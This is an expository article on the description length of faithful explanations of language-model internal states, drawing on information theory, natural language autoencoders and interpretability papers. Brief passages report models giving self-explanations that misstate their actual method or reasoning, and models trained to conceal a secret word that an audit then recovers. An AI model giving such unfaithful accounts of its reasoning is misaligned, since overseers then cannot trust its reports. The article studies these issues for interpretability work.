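# How long a faithful explanation of an AI model's internal state must be

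## Internal states, description length and faithfulness

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network: a very long series of arithmetic operations whose constants are set by training on text, not by a programmer. Nobody wrote down how such a model works, and looking at the constants doesn't explain it. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out, and some of its results are ordinary sentences about what a part of the network holds or does. Researchers hope to use those sentences to catch bad reasoning or hidden aims. Length matters for that use because a two-sentence explanation is quick to check but may omit the one thing worth knowing, while a complete one may be too long for anyone to read. Whether complete explanations must get longer as models grow, or as they compute for longer, depends on what one means by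 an explanation and what one counts as its length.

### The numbers inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a sequence of layers. At each token's position, a layer takes in a list of numbers, mixes in information from earlier positions and outputs a new list. The list at one layer and one position is an internal state. Most papers call it an activation or a vector, the mathematical name for a list of fixed length.

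GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers, and each layer produces a list of 768 numbers for every token. Given an article of 1,000 tokens, the model therefore produces 12 × 1,000 × 768 of these numbers, about 9.2 million, to predict the next token.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe these states as rich in information but, as "lists of raw numbers", opaque to a human reader. People defined the scale that gives a thermometer reading its meaning, but nobody did this for number 412 of the 768. Training determined what that number does, and its meaning lies in how the later layers use it.

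Watching when one number in a model's internal state goes up usually doesn't reveal what that number measures. The usual suspected cause is superposition, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises briefly. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features (recognisable properties of the text) than its internal state has numbers, so the features overlap and each number helps represent many of them. The 412th number, for example, might go up when the text mentions Texas, contains an unclosed bracket or includes a polite refusal.

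### How long is a description?

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something to a given reader in a given code. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) start from a sender and a receiver who agree on a decoding rule before sending anything. An object's description length is then the length of the shortest bit string that the rule decodes into it. For example, a code that uses the same number of bits for each of a teletype's 32 symbols needs 5 bits per symbol.

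A sender can do better when some messages are commoner than others. In the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, a message of probability P gets a code of −log₂ P bits, rounded up:

- A weather station reports "dry" on half of all days: −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit.
- It reports "hail" on one day in 1,024: −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits.

Any other code that the receiver can decode without ambiguity is at most a fraction of a bit shorter on average. But this length is a property of the source of the messages. As Grünwald and Vitányi point out, a source that can send only two messages conveys at most one bit each time, even if each message is an encyclopedia.

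Kolmogorov complexity drops the probabilities and looks at the single object. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops:

- Ten thousand ones in a row: "print 1, ten thousand times" is enough, so the complexity is tiny.
- Ten thousand tosses of a fair coin: almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of tosses will do.

The second line follows from counting. There are far fewer short programs than strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Kolmogorov complexity is hard to use in practice, partly because its definition puts no limit on running time. The shortest program for an object may take longer than the age of the universe to print it. In addition, no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. People use compression software such as gzip to get an upper bound, but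 they usually can't tell how far below it the true value lies.

All these lengths depend on what the reader already knows. In Shannon's theory, the sender and receiver share a table of probabilities. In Kolmogorov's, they share a programming language, and changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant is negligible for very long strings, but for a paragraph of English it can be much larger than the rest of the length. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a complexity figure for one particular string means little by itself.

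Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. An English description of an internal state is always conditional, because it relies on what the reader already knows. The single word "Texas" can convey a lot because the reader already knows where Texas is, what its capital is and what hats are associated with it. Anyone who claims that fifty words suffice to describe an internal state should also say who the reader is.

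A short description is not automatically an explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tie understanding closely to compression, since regularities make data both compressible and intelligible. But they note that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists legibility, a researcher's ability to inspect the explanation and notice when it goes wrong, as a requirement separate from faithfulness.

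### Faithful to what?

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. Most later papers cite this working definition. They also observed that nobody had made it precise, and they argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the real process, loses information, and so must differ from it on some inputs. This argument holds for any explanation too short to include everything that matters, but it does not show that every short explanation is too short. A string of ten thousand ones, for example, has a short description that loses nothing.

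Degrees of faithfulness need something to measure against, and there are three candidates.

One kind of faithfulness is to the internal state itself, which is a list of numbers. A text is faithful in this sense to the extent that someone could rebuild those numbers from it. Natural language autoencoders apply this test. They are pairs of networks in which one turns a state into English and the other turns the English back into a state.

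Another target is behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then guessed what the first model would answer for a similar patient whose profile differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

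(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the score is one third. Across the 18 models, the score ranged from 11 to about 37 percent, so the explanations contained some information about behaviour, but far from all of it.

Measures of faithfulness based only on behaviour can still disagree. For example, if a model rates a film review as positive because it contains "superb" and "delightful", either of which would have been enough, an explanation that highlights only "superb" scores well on sufficiency, since the rating stands when only the highlighted words are kept. It scores badly on comprehensiveness, which tests whether the rating falls when those words are deleted, because "delightful" keeps the rating positive. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček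 and Biega (2026) showed that these two measures, and a third that checks how well numerical weights on the input predict changes in the model's score, can disagree with one another about which of two explanations is more faithful. They conclude that the word "faithful" leaves real choices open, and that these must be made according to the explanation's purpose.

An explanation can also aim to be faithful to the model's mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's states layer by layer. The natural way to test the intermediate steps is to change an internal state and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small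 model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model uses an internal representation of Texas to reach the answer "Austin". When they replaced that representation with one of California, the answer became "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong about what the representation did, the swap would probably have failed.

Even for a simple sum, a model's account of its method can differ from the computation it performed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

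That explanation predicts the model's behaviour very well, at least for every sum the model gets right, but it is false as an account of the mechanism. Anthropic's own account is also partial, since the company warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation and can introduce artefacts. Jacovi and Goldberg had found that many of the field's tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and addition is a clear counterexample.

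A text can also convey a state accurately but misdescribe the mechanism. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", with the firing interpreted as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of that description may be enough to reconstruct the state's numerical values, so the second half could be wrong without making the reconstruction less accurate.

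Plausibility is a different property, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Carrying the 1 is plausible because it is what the reader would have done. Mayne and colleagues report a worse case, in which GPT-5.2 was given a driving dilemma where staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although a model following that plausible principle would have stayed on course again.

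Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgements of quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need it. Usefulness is also a poor guide to faithfulness. They describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though every highlight misinformed them about how the model works. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, makes the same distinction for written explanations, which may argue correctly for an answer without reflecting how the model reached it.

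### Four lengths

The length of an explanation is also ambiguous, as a chess program illustrates. At any moment the program stores a position, which corresponds to a model's internal state. There are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, an estimate Tromp made in 2021 in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* by sampling two million positions at random and checking whether each was legal. The base-2 logarithm of that number is a little under 149, so 149 bits, which fit in 19 bytes, are enough to give every position its own number.

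**Message length** is the length of the text that describes one state. In chess, that text tells a person where the pieces stand. The standard text notation for the opening position takes 56 characters, as tygxc noted on a chess forum in *On the number of chess positions*. That is about three times the 19 bytes. For a reader who knows chess, the three words "the starting position" are enough. For a language model, message length is the number of words needed to convey one list of 768 numbers, or however many the model uses, to the required accuracy.

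**Translator length** is the length of the rules that turn any state into text. For the chess program, this is the length of the manual for decoding stored positions. One format, which the chess site Lichess adapted from the engine Stockfish, starts with 64 bits that mark which squares are occupied. A manual for it would explain those bits and the rest of the format. The same manual works for every position, so it only has to be written once.

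A shorter code may need more complicated decoding instructions. In the forum exchange, Tromp called the 19-byte number "about the worst possible notation to parse", because a reader first has to reconstruct the whole scheme for numbering positions. A language model comes with no instructions for decoding its internal states, so researchers have to write them or train a second network to do the decoding.

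**Model-explanation length** is the length of a text from which a reader could work out the behaviour of the whole model. For a chess program, the reader would need to be able to work out which move it will play in any position. The source code and the constants of any neural network inside it would be enough, though somebody might find a shorter equivalent. This length has little to do with the other two. A beginner's program and a world-class one can store positions in the same 19-byte format and share a manual, yet need vastly different amounts of text to explain how they choose moves.

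**Justification length** is the length of a text showing why a computation gives the output it does. In chess, it is the length of the argument that the program's move is good. If the move is checkmate, one line is enough, even if the program searched a million positions to find it. If the move wins only after thirty more moves, the argument has to cover every defence the opponent could try. The program's size is not a guide to justification length. A program that fits on a few pages can play perfectly, given unlimited time, by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but the arguments for some of its moves could fill a library.

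## How many bits a state holds and how many a text can carry

Finding how long an explanation must be is a coding problem. A sender who knows a model's internal state writes a text, and a reader tries to recover the state from the text alone.

In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a model with about seven billion parameters that Alibaba released in 2024, the internal state is a list of 3,584 numbers. At the usual 16 bits per number, the list takes 57,344 bits. This size is a poor measure of how much information the list holds, because storing the same numbers at 32 bits each would double the size without adding information.

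### The capacity of a text

A text of n tokens carries at most n × log₂(vocabulary size) bits, because that many bits can number every possible text of that length. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17.2 bits. Writing out all 57,344 bits would therefore take at least 3,330 tokens.

Natural language autoencoders, the pairs of networks that turn a state into English and back, use far fewer tokens. The published ones write 130 tokens per state on average and never more than 150, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). At 17.2 bits per token, 150 tokens can carry at most about 2,580 bits, less than a twentieth of the state's nominal size.

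The exact vocabulary size hardly affects the ceiling. A home-made replication, nla-at-home's *nla qwen2.5 7b universal av*, confirms the count of 3,584 numbers and uses a token numbered 149,705, so the vocabulary has at least about that many entries. If it had only that many, the ceiling would drop by three bits.

A sender could reach the ceiling only by using every sequence of 150 tokens equally often, and nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. English is far more predictable, so each token carries fewer bits. In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess a text letter by letter. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives his bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1978 Cover and King got an upper bound of 1.25 from the same text by having people bet instead of guess.

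Language models now do the guessing, and a token to which the model gave probability P takes −log₂ P bits to encode. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran 925 Reddit stories through Llama-3.3-70B and found an average of 3.7 bits per token. At that rate, 150 tokens carry about 550 bits. Shannon's bounds, at 4.8 characters per token, give roughly 430 to 930 bits for the same length.

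There is no single correct number of bits per token. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four models to measure the bits per character, and found that the figure was within Shannon's bounds after 100 characters of context but still slowly falling after 10,000. The opening of a text therefore carries more bits per character than the rest, and a 150-token explanation is no longer than an opening. Its clipped style may also carry more bits per token than a story does. But some of those bits convey nothing about the state, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have their network pick each token at random according to its probabilities, so one state can produce many different texts.

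### Fewer bits for a rougher copy

A reader who can accept some error needs fewer bits. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon set out in 1959, gives the smallest number of bits (the rate) that keeps the average error (the distortion) below a chosen limit.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) applies the theory to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a state as a short list of active features. The number of active features is a proxy for the rate. The autoencoder's constants don't count towards the rate because the sender and the receiver share them. The same method works for text, where the rate is the length of the message and anything the reader can reuse for the next state counts towards translator length.

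Researchers usually report the error of a natural language autoencoder as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error ÷ variance of the states)

An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average state every time.

Take a single number that varies around its average in a bell curve, which statisticians call a Gaussian distribution. With one bit, the sender can say whether the number is above or below average, and the reader can then guess the average of that half. This gives an FVE of 0.64. The theoretical limit for one bit per number is 0.75, which a sender can approach only by coding many numbers together. At that limit, each further bit per number cuts the remaining squared error to a quarter. For d independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, the fewest bits that achieve a given FVE are:

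R = (d/2) × log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

For Qwen's 3,584 numbers, this comes to:

- FVE of 0.70: 1,792 × log₂(1/0.30), or about 3,110 bits
- FVE of 0.75: 3,584 bits, one for each number
- FVE of 0.99: about 11,900 bits

### A score that should be out of reach

Texts of at most 150 tokens have reached an FVE of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B, after training that rewarded one network for writing texts from which another could rebuild the state. The model card for the published version, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, lists a slightly higher FVE of 0.752 for layer 20. By the formula, 0.70 takes 3,110 bits and 0.752 takes about 3,600, but 150 tokens carry at most 2,580. The best possible FVE would be 0.63 with 2,580 bits and 0.19 with the 550 bits of ordinary English.

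So the formula's assumptions must be wrong for these states. It assumes that the 3,584 numbers are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, which is the case that needs the most bits for a given total variance.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that all directions (weighted combinations of the 3,584 numbers) have equal variance. Some probably vary much more than others from one state to the next, and a good code assigns its bits to those. The best scheme for Gaussian states sets a threshold θ. A direction with variance below θ gets no bits, and one with a larger variance σ² gets ½ log₂(σ²/θ) bits.

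Suppose 358 of the 3,584 directions hold 90 percent of the variance, in equal shares. An FVE of 0.70 allows an error of 30 percent of the variance. Ignoring the other 3,226 directions uses up 10 percent, which leaves 20 percent to spread over the 358. Each of those needs ½ log₂(0.9/0.2), or 1.08 bits. The total is about 390 bits, which ordinary English can carry in 150 tokens.

Variances in real models can be about this uneven. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits them with a power law, in which the k-th largest variance is proportional to k^−α. The top tenth of directions holds over 90 percent of the variance when α is 1.5 or more, but more than half of the directions are needed to hold that much when α is about 0.8. The fits are for activations inside each layer's feed-forward block, so α may be different for the state that Qwen's layer 20 passes on. But the threshold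 scheme gives the bits needed for any α. The table shows the results for an FVE of 0.70, for a state as wide as Qwen's and for one twice as wide.

| Variance of the k-th direction | Bits for 3,584 numbers | Bits for 7,168 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| equal for all k | 3,110 | 6,230 |
| proportional to k^−0.8 | 1,510 | 2,900 |
| proportional to k^−1 | 500 | 820 |
| proportional to k^−1.5 | 12 | 12 |

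Doubling the width of the state doubles the message length only if the variance is spread evenly across its dimensions. If α is 1, the length grows by about 60 percent, and if α is 1.5, it barely grows. Descriptions of a larger model's states therefore don't necessarily need to be longer, at least if α and the required FVE stay the same as models get wider.

An α of about 1 would be enough to reconcile 0.70 with ordinary English, but uneven variance may not be the whole explanation. States might fall into clusters, so that naming the cluster would describe much of the state. Memorisation could also help, since a network that had memorised a million states could identify any one of them from a 20-bit number, and the model card's 0.752 comes from training data.

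Two other features of these states make little difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every state to the same overall length before they measure the error, so the text doesn't have to convey how large the state was. This saves only one number out of 3,584. Torrielli and colleagues point out that models of this kind concentrate their largest values in a few entries, which are mostly the same whatever the input. An entry that is always large has a large average, but FVE counts only variation around the average.

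### Packing a long passage into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a single vector, or list of numbers, can hold. They froze a language model, put one adjustable vector in front of a passage, and tuned the vector until the model could predict the passage from it, using a new vector for each passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, they could recover passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector with more than 99 percent accuracy.

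Some of that comes from the model's own ability to predict English. To measure the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues calculated how many bits the model needs to encode a passage without the vector, and subtracted the number it needs with the vector. The vector reduced the total by about 4,870 bits on novels from Project Gutenberg and 4,770 on fan fiction that was too recent for the model to have seen. On random words, which the model can hardly predict, the longest recoverable passage shrank to 792 tokens, but the reduction was still 4,540 bits. So the limit is on bits, not tokens. That is about 1.2 bits for each number in the vector, compared with a nominal 16.

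Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, one vector held 512 tokens and sixteen together held 7,168, or 14 times as many.

The 99 percent criterion was too lenient. Kuratov and colleagues had scored each token with all the correct earlier tokens supplied. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues instead had the model write from the vector using its own earlier tokens, and early mistakes threw off the rest of the text. Vectors that scored 99.96 percent under the old test recovered only 40 percent of a passage on average, ranging from hardly any of it to nearly all.

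Their own method lengthens the passage one token at a time until they can no longer get an exact copy. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 1,438 tokens on average and saved about 4,390 bits. The stricter test therefore lowers the capacity estimate by only about a tenth.

A 150-token text can't carry 4,390 bits, so no translator could describe all such vectors exactly at that length. But the researchers built these vectors by optimisation and fed them in at the model's input, and a state that a model computes while reading a news article may hold far fewer bits.

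How many tokens a vector can carry depends on the model reading it as well as on the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly and repeated the test. With Qwen3-8B, a vector of the same size held 119 tokens when the model had one layer, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. SmolLM2-1.7B was an exception to this rise with depth, holding 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all of them, although Tarasov and colleagues describe the rise as holding in every model family.

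A model that can recite a passage from a vector can't necessarily make use of it. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible of four continuations, Llama-3.1-8B normally scored 62 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Its score fell to 41 percent when Tarasov and colleagues put a vector in front of the passage, even though the vector encoded that passage perfectly.

### A reader who already has the input

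These calculations assume that the reader sees only the explanation. A reader who also has the input and the model can compute the state exactly, because the state is the result of fixed arithmetic on the input. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(state | input, model) is therefore only about the length of an instruction like "stop at layer 20, token 412". Choosing one of Qwen's 28 layers and one of 1,000 tokens takes 15 bits.

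The input also limits how much a state can hold. At the first token of a text, the state can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary, so it holds at most 17.2 bits, despite its nominal capacity of 57,344 bits. After 100 tokens of ordinary English, it holds at most about 370 bits on average.

This creates a loophole for natural language autoencoders. The network that rebuilds the state starts out as a copy of the model's earlier layers. If the explanation only copied the input, this network could recompute the state almost perfectly, but a person who had already read the input would learn nothing.

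Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that full copying is impossible in their set-up, because their texts have fewer than 500 tokens and the inputs are longer. This rules out word-for-word copying, but a text could still hold the input in compressed form. At the ceiling of 17.2 bits per token, 150 tokens of gibberish could encode about 700 tokens of ordinary English. They found that some explanations quote sentences from the input, but quotation doesn't dominate.

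An explanation adds almost no information, measured in bits, for someone who already has the input and the model. People who have both still want explanations because they can't tell what the model is about to do by looking at the input or at 3,584 numbers.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from a similar puzzle about intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to somebody who can't decrypt them.

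Their solution is to make the reader part of the definition. The reader has a set V of permitted ways to turn evidence into predictions, and must always be free to ignore the evidence. Let X be the evidence and Y the thing that the reader wants to know. Then:

- H_V(Y|X) is the reader's remaining uncertainty: the lowest average of −log₂(probability given to the true answer) that any method in V achieves with the evidence.
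- H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity without the evidence.
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X) is the usable information, or V-information.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has registered that it is being tested, and the answer is yes half the time. Without evidence, the auditor's uncertainty is 1 bit. A printout of the 3,584 numbers leaves it at 1 bit, so the printout supplies no usable information. If a two-sentence explanation lets the auditor answer correctly nine times out of ten, with 90 percent confidence, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the explanation supplies 0.53 usable bits. If a network wrote the explanation from the numbers alone, all the information the explanation gives about the answer was already in the numbers.

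When V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, and processing the evidence cannot increase it. For a limited reader, processing can increase usable information a lot, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not contradict the first result, since processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

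An auditor usually has the input too, so the explanation should get credit only for what it adds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the usable information that another variable doesn't already provide. With the input as that variable, an explanation that the model is processing text about dogs would get no credit if the auditor had just read the input and it was an article about greyhounds.

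Explanations can pass this stricter test. Torrielli and colleagues applied published autoencoders to models that had been separately trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They gave every model the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. The explanation named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of token positions, and one of the other models' words at no more than 2.8 percent. The prompt alone was not enough to identify the word. The prompt and the altered model together contained all the information needed to work it out, but not in a form that a person could read.

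FVE measures usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a reader who predicts Y using a linear formula with Gaussian error of fixed size, usable information equals the explained part of Y's variance. The same algebra works if a neural network makes the predictions. An autoencoder's FVE therefore measures only how much its texts help the reconstructing network recover the 3,584 numbers. A person reading the same text has different abilities, usually wants to know something else, and may lack concepts that the text relies on.

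## Why a short code can need a long text

Chess players number the openings from A00 to E99, and B90 stands for the Najdorf variation of the Sicilian Defence. There are 500 codes, so picking one takes just under 9 bits. A tournament player who sees "B90" can set up the position and knows roughly what both sides will try to do next. A faithful explanation for someone who has never played takes pages, because it has to include the moves, the rules of the game, and some account of why a player would want this position.

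The code is short because the writer and the tournament player share a codebook, a list of what each code means. Training gives the later layers of a language model something like a codebook for the states that the earlier layers produce, but people don't have that codebook.

### Paying for the codebook

A fair measure of compression counts the instructions for decompressing as well as the compressed string, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out. For an explanation, the sum is:

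total length = length of the definitions + length of the messages that use them

Suppose a network's code has 1,024 symbols, so each takes 10 bits, and defining any one of them takes a 100-word paragraph. At the 3.7 bits per token that Zhong and colleagues measured for stories, the paragraph carries about 480 bits. The symbol only picks out one of the 1,024 entries, and the extra 470 bits convey what that entry contains.

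Repeating the 100-word paragraph at every use takes 100n words for n uses, while defining a one-word name once and then using it takes 100 + n. The name takes 101 words instead of 100 for a single use, but 102 instead of 200 for two, so it saves words from the second use onward.

Often there is a cheaper alternative, such as a rough phrase of five words that is good enough for the purpose. The comparison is then between 5n and 100 + n. They are equal at 25 uses, and the name pays from the 26th. In general, if the definition takes D words, the name w words and the workaround p words, naming pays when:

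n > D / (p − w)

The same calculation applies to the whole code. Suppose every message contains ten symbols, all symbols are equally common, and the writer defines each symbol the first time it appears.

| Messages read so far | Symbols defined so far | Average words per message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | about 640 | about 650 |
| 1,000 | nearly all 1,024 | about 110 |
| 10,000 | 1,024 | about 20 |

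The definitions count toward translator length and the names toward message length. A regular reader can spread the work of learning the definitions over thousands of messages, but an auditor who looks at one suspicious state has to do all that work for a single message.

### The invariance theorem

The same cost appears in Kolmogorov complexity as the constant by which a change of programming language can shift every length. The invariance theorem makes this exact. Write K_A(x) for the complexity of x in language A. For any two universal languages A and B, meaning languages in which one can write any program at all, there is a number c such that, for every string x:

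|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

To prove this, we put an interpreter for language B, written in A, in front of the shortest program for x in B. This gives a program in A that outputs x, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped, so c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, whatever x is. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves the same for conditional complexity.

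*Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's 1965 guess about the size of c. He expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be nearly the same in all of them. But a 150-token explanation carries only about 550 bits, so c could be as large as the explanation itself.

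Kolmogorov was thinking of reasonable languages. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build an unreasonable one. The method is to change an ordinary language so that a very short program runs a chosen long one. The long program's output then has a very short description in the new language, but its shortest description in the old language is as long as ever. The theorem still holds, because c is larger by enough to cover the difference. Training might similarly give a network short internal codes for whatever patterns help it predict text, whether or not people have words for them.

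When one of the "languages" is a human mind, the interpreter is a text that teaches a person the network's concepts. The theorem guarantees that such a text exists if the person has unlimited time and paper. For example, the text could list all the network's constants and explain how to do the arithmetic by hand. For a model with seven billion constants of 16 bits each, the list would be 112 billion bits long, and reading it would not help the person understand the network. A much shorter text might teach the concepts better, but the theorem gives no way to find it or estimate its length. The theorem therefore doesn't show that English can describe a network's states almost as briefly as the network encodes them.

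### Splitting the cost in two

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that keeps the cost of the concepts separate. They treat a model as a wiring diagram of boxes, each of which computes something, and an explanation as an assignment of human terms to the boxes. The compositional description length of the explanation is:

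L = L_rep + L_int

- **L_rep**, the representation complexity, is the number of bits needed to specify the wiring and what each box computes.
- **L_int**, the interpretation complexity, is the number of bits needed to specify the rule that turns what the boxes compute into human terms.

L_rep depends only on the model, while L_int also depends on the interpreter. L_int is larger when the boxes compute things very different from any concept the interpreter has.

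Their theorem is that the shortest description of the explanation is no longer than L. The wiring and the boxes determine what the whole model computes, and applying the rule to what it computes produces the explanation. The wiring, the boxes and the rule are therefore enough to write the explanation out. (Strictly, the bound also needs a small constant for the instructions that join these pieces.) This is only an upper bound. The explanation may be far shorter than L, so the theorem doesn't show that any explanation has to be long.

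Gauderis and colleagues work through a toy model that takes 64 input numbers and decides which of two animals and which of two colours they represent. They charge 8 bits for each constant and 16 for each box or wire:

- One box that connects every input to every output: 2,096 bits.
- Separate boxes for animal and colour, both of which read from a shared box: 1,824 bits.
- The same boxes, but with the colour box cut off from the shared one: 1,744 bits.

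All three figures are for L_rep. The example has no figure for L_int, only the argument that separating colour from animal doesn't raise it. That argument is easy to accept here because people already have words for animals and colours.

In less familiar cases, L_int could determine whether a rearrangement shortens the explanation. By Gauderis and colleagues' criterion, it does so only if it saves at least as many bits in L_rep as it adds to L_int. The last step above saved 80 bits. If the resulting box had needed another 100-word paragraph to define it, at about 480 bits, the simpler model would have had the longer explanation.

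They suggest designing the code for L_rep so that structures people find easier to interpret get shorter descriptions. Every compression would then satisfy the criterion. But designing such a code requires knowing which structures people find easier, and that is what L_int was supposed to measure. They also acknowledge that standard complexity measures assume an interpreter with unlimited computing capacity, which is a poor model of a human.

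### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for the concepts that machines use. They accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept if the description can be any length, but they object to having to repeat it. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

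A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one particular table would be used too rarely to save more space than its definition takes up in the codebook, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing.

Hewitt and colleagues also worry that familiar words mislead. OpenAI researchers found a single number inside a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded readers that the network's version of sentiment might differ from the human one.

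Researchers make a new word by adding an entry to a model's vocabulary and adjusting only the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the word produce the desired answers. In one test, they asked Gemma, a Google model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. It chose 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number. Adding a word trained to mean "diverse" to the prompt raised that chance substantially.

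That experiment taught a human concept to a machine. To teach a machine's concept to people, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on Gemma's ratings of its own answers, so that the word would stand for the qualities Gemma rates highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. One of the "not good" answers refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, which fits the low marks Gemma often gave refusals. The difference in ratings is small, and people still had to read the answers to work out what the word meant.

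Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then compared words with paragraphs. They trained words for seven kinds of answer, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, on a small version of Gemma. They asked Gemma twelve questions about what each word meant, and had a second model condense the replies into a paragraph. They then replaced the word in the prompt with either the paragraph or a one-word synonym Gemma had suggested. The table shows how far each version moved Gemma from its normal behaviour towards the target, averaged over the seven words.

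| Text in the prompt | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The learned word | 92% |
| The paragraph | 83% |
| The best one-word synonym | 39% |
| The first one-word synonym | 25% |

This closely resembles the 10-bit symbol that takes a paragraph to define, except that a learned word can hold far more than an ordinary word. It is a list of numbers that training can set freely, and Kuratov and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 tokens of text into one such list. The concepts used to train the learned words also already had short English names, so the synonyms scored low because Gemma failed to find the right word, not because English lacks one. And the paragraph sometimes missed the concept. One learned word, which made Gemma use "like" more often, closed the whole gap, but the paragraph for it closed only 32 percent.

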